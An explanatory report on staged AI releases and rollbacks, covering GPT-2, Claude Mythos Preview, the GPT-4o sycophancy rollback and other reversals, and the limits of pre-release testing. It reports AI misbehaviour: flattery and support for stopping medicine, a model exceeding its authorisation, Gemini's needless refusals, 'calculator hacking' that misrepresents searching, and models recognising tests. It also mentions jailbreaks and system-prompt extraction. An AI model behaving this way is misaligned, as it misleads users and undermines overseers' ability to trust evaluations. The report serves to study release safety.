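# Rolling back AI model releases on the basis of post-deployment evidence

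## What is a rollback, and where does it fit in a staged release?

A rollback replaces a released AI model, or an update to one, with an earlier version. It is one of several things a developer can do when it learns something after release that would have changed its decision to release. This happens often because developers make that decision on incomplete evidence. Before release, a developer can run its own tests and invite some outsiders to run theirs, but it cannot observe what millions of people will ask of the model, or how hard a few of them will work to misuse it. After release, the developer learns more from use, incidents and outside research, and has to reconsider the release when customers already rely on the model.

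Withholding a model means deciding, before any release, not to make it available, or not yet. OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Once a model is out, the mildest remedy is a patch, which keeps the model but changes its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter on requests. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, patched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

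Reversal is the general word for the stronger measures: rollback, suspension and withdrawal. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model flatter users. A suspension cuts off access but leaves open the possibility of return, as when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. A withdrawal ends access because of a problem, with no return planned. The classic example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft removed and apologised for after internet trolls sent it offensive phrases until it produced offensive tweets of its own (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

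Retirement looks much like withdrawal to a user, but it happens for a different reason. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages (active, legacy, deprecated and retired), and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, though nothing had gone wrong with the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes such retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models public. Users who valued the model still lost it, a drawback that Anthropic acknowledges.

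### The steps of a release

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a model in steps, to more people or with fewer limits each time, and decides after each step what to do next. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted release methods into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and described how more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder to control. Solaiman counts staged release as one of the six levels, but it is easier to understand as a route through the others. A cautious route today has about five steps, though few releases include them all and many stop before the last.

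A staged release starts inside the company, where employees use the model for their own work and the developer learns how it behaves on long, real tasks. The developer can easily end access at this stage because nobody outside the company has it. The step is still risky when the model can act on the company's own systems. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely from 24 February 2026. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour review for the first time, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Anthropic described the review in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. In a separate risk report, it considered how a model with such access could tamper with the company's systems or alter the results of its safety research, which is harm that switching the model off afterwards would not repair.

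The developer next gives access to outside testers it trusts, such as government bodies and academic groups, who bring expertise it lacks. Those who tested Mythos Preview looked at cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. How much the developer can take back at this stage depends on the kind of access the testers have. OpenAI gave its GPT-2 partners the model itself under a legal agreement, a secure interface to it, or both. The agreement limited partners to approved research uses, forbade them to pass the model on, required a progress update every four weeks and let either side end the arrangement at 30 days' notice. But the developer cannot use such an agreement to recover a copy that has been stolen or leaked, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that the risk of premature release in these ways grows with the number of partners.

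In a limited release, a small share of users begin to use the model for purposes the developer did not choose. They normally reach it through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests), while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore watch for risky activity, cap requests and revoke a single user's access. Solaiman points out that the developer cannot fully see whether users share their passwords or screens. If the model misbehaves, few people have come to depend on it, and the previous version is probably still running for everyone else.

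General access opens the model to anyone who signs up, including the most persistent attackers and the people with the most unusual requests. The developer learns far more than before and can still cut off access, because the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. But the developer cannot take back the answers that people already have, or prevent the loss that removal causes to those who have built their work around the model.

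In the last step, open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download, run and change. Researchers gain the most from this step. However, the developer can no longer see much of how the model is used, users can disable content filters, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

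### GPT-2: evidence for releasing more

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, the model could write several more paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the size. The company said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and promised to return to the question in six months.

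MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) noted that OpenAI moved to what it called a "staged release" only later, in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. OpenAI reasoned that this version was easier to misuse than the smallest one but much less so than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar. The second reason concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August, and the full model in November.

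Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, reasoning that public discussion might give early warning of private work. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people who understood little about the technology, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. It found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminal groups, which do not plan in public.

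Meanwhile, four research partners examined the unreleased full model, and their results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size added little credibility. By contrast, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on extremist writings and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, well below the 99.9% or more that OpenAI had said in August a working detector would probably need.

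In the August post, OpenAI also said that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan. OpenAI released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That finding was only an absence of observed misuse, and the monitoring mostly caught amateurs. Middlebury had shown that misuse was feasible. In favor of release, Cornell had found only a small difference between the two largest versions, and other groups had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 gave less protection each month. OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to risk, which was that it wanted to provide the research community with a test case of a full staged release. Some researchers thought the staged release had achieved little. Chip Huyen, an engineer at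 Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the work was too easy to replicate for staging to help much, though it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had helped to publish a replica of the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

Evidence gathered after the first release led OpenAI to reverse its decision to withhold the full model. Every revision widened access, so OpenAI never had to roll anything back. It could not have done so anyway, because it released the model in increasing sizes and published the weights each time. If spammers had taken up the 774-million-parameter version in September, OpenAI could have withheld the full model, but the spammers would still have had the smaller one.

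### Claude Mythos Preview: a release staged by audience

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners with access to the model, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code.

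Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at computer security. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Attackers could use the model to find such flaws too, so Anthropic gave system owners a head start. Anthropic stated in the system card that its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which risks require which safeguards, did not require the restriction. Anthropic imposed it at its own discretion and could lift it the same way. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting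 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Before going further, Anthropic wanted to learn how defenders would cope with a large number of newly discovered flaws and whether it could build safeguards that reliably blocked the dangerous uses. It promised a public report on the first question within 90 days and planned to test the safeguards first on a less risky model.

Early results for defenders were mixed. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real. But of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had by then reported to maintainers, only 75 had been patched, and some maintainers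 had asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers customarily get 90 days, and most of that time remained, which explains part of the shortfall. Still, finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, which is an argument for giving defenders a longer head start.

The safeguards progressed faster than the patches. In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme would extend to about 150 more organisations and repeated that the company had yet to develop the safeguards it needed. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which it introduced as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had taken under three months to go from calling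 all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. The work was presumably far along by 2 June, since Anthropic later said it had doubled the staff on it in the month before launch. But the June post set no test for the safeguards to pass, so outsiders could not judge whether the condition for the next step had been met.

The restricted stage also provided little evidence about attacks on the model's safeguards, because partners who have the model to defend their own software have little reason to attack them. Anthropic normally learns about such attacks by rewarding people who report them and by monitoring misuse. Because so few people had Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew on both sources only as they applied to its generally available models. The partners' work therefore revealed a great deal about the world's software but much less about how Fable 5's safeguards would hold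 up in public. That evidence required general access. It arrived three days after launch, and Anthropic could act on it because it had never released the weights.

Mythos Preview and GPT-2 both count as staged releases, but staging alone does not show that a developer is being cautious. Solaiman defines the practice as release in stages "over a predetermined amount of time", and a developer can follow such a timetable to the end regardless of what happens along the way. The public then gets the same model a few months later. A pause between stages protects people when the developer uses it to look for problems and can act on them. A staged release is cautious only if problems found at one stage can lead the developer to stop the next, or to reverse it if it has already happened.

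## What happened when AI models were pulled after release?

The public knows more about OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 than about any other reversal, because the company published two accounts of it within days. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty.

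### How the GPT-4o update got through testing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI first fine-tunes a base model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and the training system scores each answer and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the resulting model.

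For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

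Before launch, OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and tracking their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it.

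The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

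OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' unease. It released the update, citing users' good response in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. It partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Either an improved model or one that had learned to flatter would have done well on the test, so OpenAI could hardly tell from a good result which one it had.

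### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. For the next two days it monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives with every conversation. This was a fast way to reduce the harm because it needed no retraining. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

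A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both versions of the prompt. According to Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), the older one instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and the newer one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". New instructions have limited effect when the problem comes from training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that developers who try to stop a model from flattering people might instead teach it to flatter them only when they won't notice. Going back to the earlier version avoided this difficulty. That version was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026).

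### Was the later evidence stronger?

Most of the evidence the public saw after launch was posts by users. Many shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they had written, and one person on Reddit said it had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that the update could also validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. But neither of its accounts gives a figure for how often the new model flattered people, or how much more often it did so than the old one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so some alarming screenshots would probably appear after any update.

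Still, the posts were in some ways better evidence than the testers' impressions. "Slightly off" could mean many things, but a screenshot showed the fault, and anyone could check it by trying a similar prompt. The posts also made it clearer why the fault mattered, because excessive praise is dangerous when someone asks whether to stop a treatment, even if it is only a matter of taste in feedback on an essay outline.

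Users also had longer to form an opinion. In its first account, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Goldman enjoyed ChatGPT calling her material "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal" until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Ratings given straight after an answer don't capture doubts like hers, which develop later.

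However, OpenAI could have obtained much of this evidence before launch by writing test prompts in which a user proposes something foolish and counting how often the model approved. The testers had already noticed that something was wrong, and following it up would only have delayed the launch. The evidence after launch was somewhat stronger, but the larger change was that ignoring the problem now meant publicly defending a model that broke OpenAI's own Model Spec, which has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI also had a working earlier version to return to, so it did not need to measure the problem precisely before acting.

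### What OpenAI changed

Before the rollback, OpenAI tested for problems such as hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception mainly to track progress. Afterwards it said that these problems, and problems with reliability or personality, could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which it had failed to do in April. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

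All of these changes concern the decision to launch. OpenAI did not say what evidence would make it roll back the next update, or how quickly it would act.

OpenAI used its new discretion in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. So a model's behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when the model acts on people's behalf and exceeds its instructions.

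In the second decision, by contrast, OpenAI released an update despite worse test results. In late October it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reported that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on OpenAI's main test of health questions, adjusted for answer length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8.

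That choice may have been reasonable, because the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI also disclosed the decline, as it had promised in 2025. But outsiders cannot easily judge the trade-off, because OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart and, according to a specialist site that Infobae cites, its release note gave no comparative results on flattery. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI may block a launch over a rise in errors, but it decides each time whether the rise justifies doing so.

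### Other voluntary reversals

Other developers have reversed releases without being ordered to, though sometimes under heavy pressure. The reversal in the last row of the table loosened a restriction.

| Case | Time from release to reversal | Evidence | Who supplied it | What the developer removed | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay (2016) | Less than a day | Racist and sexist tweets | Twitter users, including those who provoked it | The whole chatbot | Only briefly, by accident |
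| Meta's Galactica (2022) | About three days | Fluent but false scientific text | Scientists and other users of the demo | The public demo; the weights stayed available | No |
| Gemini's images of people (2024) | About three weeks | Historically inaccurate images and needless refusals | Users, on social media | Images of people only | Yes, from August 2024 |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Three days after full rollout | Flattery and support for bad decisions | Users, and OpenAI's own monitoring | The update | Not in that form |
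| Gemma in Google AI Studio (2025) | Months | An invented accusation against a US senator | The senator | Access through one website | Access by API never stopped |
| Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development (2026) | One day | Objections to a published policy | AI researchers and developers | The secrecy; the limits stayed | No |

In every case, people outside the company supplied much or all of the evidence that became public. Tay was the most extreme example because Microsoft had designed it to learn from conversation, and hostile users exploited this. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Tay denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Scientists who tried the demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific literature, found that it produced convincing text with invented facts and references even without such provocation.

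The time from release to reversal includes the time a problem takes to surface and the time the developer takes to respond. Most of the variation in the table comes from how long problems took to surface. Google launched Gemini's image feature around the start of February 2024 and paused it about three weeks later, but Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes the inaccurate images as going viral in the same week as the pause. Similarly, Google had offered open-weight Gemma models in AI Studio, a website for developers, for months before Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from the site within days of her complaint.

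Developers also tended to remove as little as they could. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people but left the rest of the app running. It took Gemma off a website where, Google said, non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, but kept it available to software developers through the API. Meta closed Galactica's demo without trying to recall the weights. Only Microsoft took down a whole product, Tay, which was an experiment less than a day old. These cases show that developers will act quickly when doing so disrupts little, but they are weak evidence about what a developer would do if it had to remove a model that many businesses relied on and had no earlier version to offer.

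The Gemini and GPT-4o failures both arose because the developer had tuned the model towards something reasonable without testing what would happen if it went too far. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google wanted a request for a picture of football players to produce a range of people, but failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google, like OpenAI, promised better checks before launch. In a memo to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed "improved launch processes" and more testing among the remedies.

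Neither Google nor Microsoft set a precise condition for return. Raghavan promised that Google would significantly improve the feature and test it extensively before turning it back on. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Microsoft never officially restored Tay, so what began as a suspension became a withdrawal. Tay came back only once, when Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter while testing it on 30 March 2016, a week after the original launch, and it was soon tweeting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

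### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use for frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. When Fable 5 detected a request covered by its cybersecurity or biology safeguards, it openly passed the user to a weaker model. For requests about AI development, Anthropic instead made Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user. The system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed several ways of doing this, including rewriting the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

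Critics found the relevant paragraph in the 319-page document within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported objections from open-source researchers, former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised by the next day and said it would make the limits visible.

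The critics had no evidence that the hidden limits had harmed anyone, and the facts they relied on came from Anthropic. The company learned from them only how strongly people objected. That was still relevant to its decision, because the 0.03% estimate left out much of the downside. It counted the requests that the limits would affect, but anyone who used Fable 5 for AI work now had reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

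Anthropic said, in an explanation Willison reproduced, that it originally hid the safeguard so it could release it quickly with few false alarms. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. The company warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests, so the reversal made the restriction more transparent but may not have loosened it. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but said Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

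The loosening was clearer in August, when Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards because they caught too many harmless questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the change cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help users with more of their everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

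### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Outsiders usually learn of a reversal because they noticed the problem first. OpenAI had not announced the April update, so if only its own staff had spotted the flattery, it could have restored the old version over a weekend with little explanation. Developers can also make a product worse without announcing it. Earlier in 2026, Goldman reports, users complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code and made it perform worse.

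The table also leaves out cases in which a developer received similar evidence and kept the model running, so nobody can use it to work out how often such evidence leads to a reversal. News coverage adds a bias towards consumer products that fail in public. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) gives two examples from the summer of 2026: an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted a day and a photo tool on Instagram that lasted a week.

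This selection probably exaggerates both the role of outsiders and the speed of the response. Almost every failure in the table was obvious from a single answer or image. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to some patients, or useful help to a skilled attacker, might produce nothing that a user would think to post. Finding such a problem could take months of deliberate study, and perhaps only the developer would have the data. The selection is less likely to explain why developers tended to remove as little as possible, since the public is most likely to miss small, quiet changes.

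## What does public use reveal that earlier tests miss?

Public use reveals rare failures because it involves so many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. A failure can be too rare to appear in testing and still happen many times a day after release. Public use also reveals failures that tests miss because the tests do not resemble what people do with the model.

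### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no harmful responses, the true rate of harmful responses may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 10,000 such tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a week, a rate below that bound could still mean up to 300,000 harmful conversations each week.

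Larger samples can reveal rarer behaviours, but only in proportion to their size. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.003%. At a billion conversations a week, that rate would still mean 30,000 cases a week. To rule out more than 100 a week, a developer would need about 30 million clean tests. Missing such rare cases hardly matters if the fault is an awkward tone, but it matters a great deal if the model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, because a single case could be a disaster.

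A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. They used the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict how risky the worst queries in a larger sample would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts could warn a developer of a danger that ordinary tests had missed, but a tenfold error is large for a release decision.

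### When tests do not resemble real use

Both the 3/n rule and the forecasts assume that the tests are a random sample of what people will ask, but they rarely are. Developers write many test prompts themselves, or choose real ones that have caused trouble before, because a random sample would contain few dangerous requests. These difficult tests usually exaggerate how often a model fails, but they can leave out situations in which it fails most.

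Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well one such test set, made up of real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave, predicted the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The test set predicted the direction of the change in only seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect test score. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 responses.

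Tests also tend to be shorter than the conversations that go wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. Some risks appear only across separate conversations, when a person shows signs of distress in one and makes an innocent-looking request in another. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company now gives the model short notes on earlier warning signs in rare, high-risk cases. It also trained the model to connect such signs within a conversation, which improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% in its internal tests of long conversations.

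Public release can reveal uses that developers had not thought of and so could not write tests for. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

People also attach new tools to a model after its release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) pointed out in *Deployment corrections* that outside tools and new ways of building agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can make a released model more capable than the one its developer tested. Testing a model with its tools is difficult even when the developer knows which ones it will have. If testers let an unreleased model change real files or send real messages, the test itself could cause the damage they are worried about. At the digital bank Nubank, the team that tests customer-service agents therefore uses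 made-up responses from any tool that could change something. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes the method, acknowledges that this leaves side effects and lasting changes to stored data untested.

The 3/n rule is almost useless when attackers are determined, because they try variations until they find a jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block), which they can then reuse or share. A request that would turn up once in a million random conversations may be the only one an attacker sends. Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

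Other harms develop too slowly for any test before release to detect. O'Brien and colleagues cite job losses that leave a critical industry more vulnerable. Emotional dependence is a more familiar example. A two-week test cannot show whether a year of daily conversations with a chatbot leaves a lonely person more isolated.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own behaviour and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Spotting a test when asked does not mean a model will do so unprompted or change its behaviour. But in tests designed to catch deception or cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in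 1.2–26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, also concluded that some models can tell tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

OpenAI has tried to close part of this gap by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues took people's past conversations with one model, removed identifying information, cut each off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. A language-model grader then counted the failures. This method predicted the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the older test set. Because the prompts came from real users, they also gave the new model few signs that it was being tested.

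The method was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. In a separate experiment on coding agents, another model imitated the agents' tools, with access to the original code and past results, and a judge model could hardly tell the simulated work from real work.

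OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes the method as one of several checks the company now uses before release. The method should catch more ordinary failures, but it starts from what people asked the previous model. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, the old conversations will contain few requests for it. The method can also still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, but with a billion conversations a week, it would happen about 100 times each week.

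### Where the evidence comes from after release

Post-deployment evidence is anything learned about a model after its release. It comes from several sources, each prone to its own errors. The delays below are approximate.

| Source | What it shows | Usual delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often a known problem occurs | Hours to weeks | False alarms, missed cases and excluded users |
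| User reports | Faults that people notice and mind | Hours to days | Under-reporting of private or subtle harm; surges after publicity |
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | Ways around the safeguards | Days to months | Proof that an attack works, but not that anyone has used it |
| Threat-intelligence reports | How known attackers use the model | Weeks to months | Only the attackers whom the developer caught and chose to describe |
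| Outside evaluations | Behaviour in tests the developer did not design | Weeks to months | Small samples; test accounts that differ from real ones |
| Incident databases | Patterns across companies and years | Weeks to years | Dependence on publicity; no count of total use |
| Lawsuits | Detailed histories of individual harm | Months to years | Contested causes, one-sided early filings and no comparison group |

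Of the sources in the table, only usage logs let a developer calculate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. To protect privacy, the developer can remove names and account details, have a model label the conversations, and publish only totals. Privacy and technical limits also mean that some conversations are left out. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. A fault that mainly affected companies would barely show up in their figures.

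Even a reliable count of misbehaviour does not show that a new model caused a change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, though the largest differences were between models. While a model is in service, people use ChatGPT differently in exam season, and OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model. A developer can separate these effects from those of a new model by running the old and new versions side by side with similar users. This works only if the developer measures the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o.

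User reports come in quickly, but people complain only about what bothers them, and someone whose delusion the chatbot encourages may be delighted with it. Publicity leads to over-reporting, because many people go looking for a fault once it is in the news. Bug bounties and threat-intelligence reports cover misuse that ordinary users never see, but neither gives a reliable count of attacks. A lack of reports may mean that attackers are rare or that they are careful, which was also a limitation of OpenAI's monitoring of forums for misuse of GPT-2.

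Outside evaluators can test what the developer overlooked or preferred not to publish, but the developer can dispute whether their tests reflect real use. In October 2026, OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT put average use at under 15 minutes a day. The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that the teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing might have finished before then, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked to a parent's long enough for alerts to become active, and that none of those accounts produced a timely alert.

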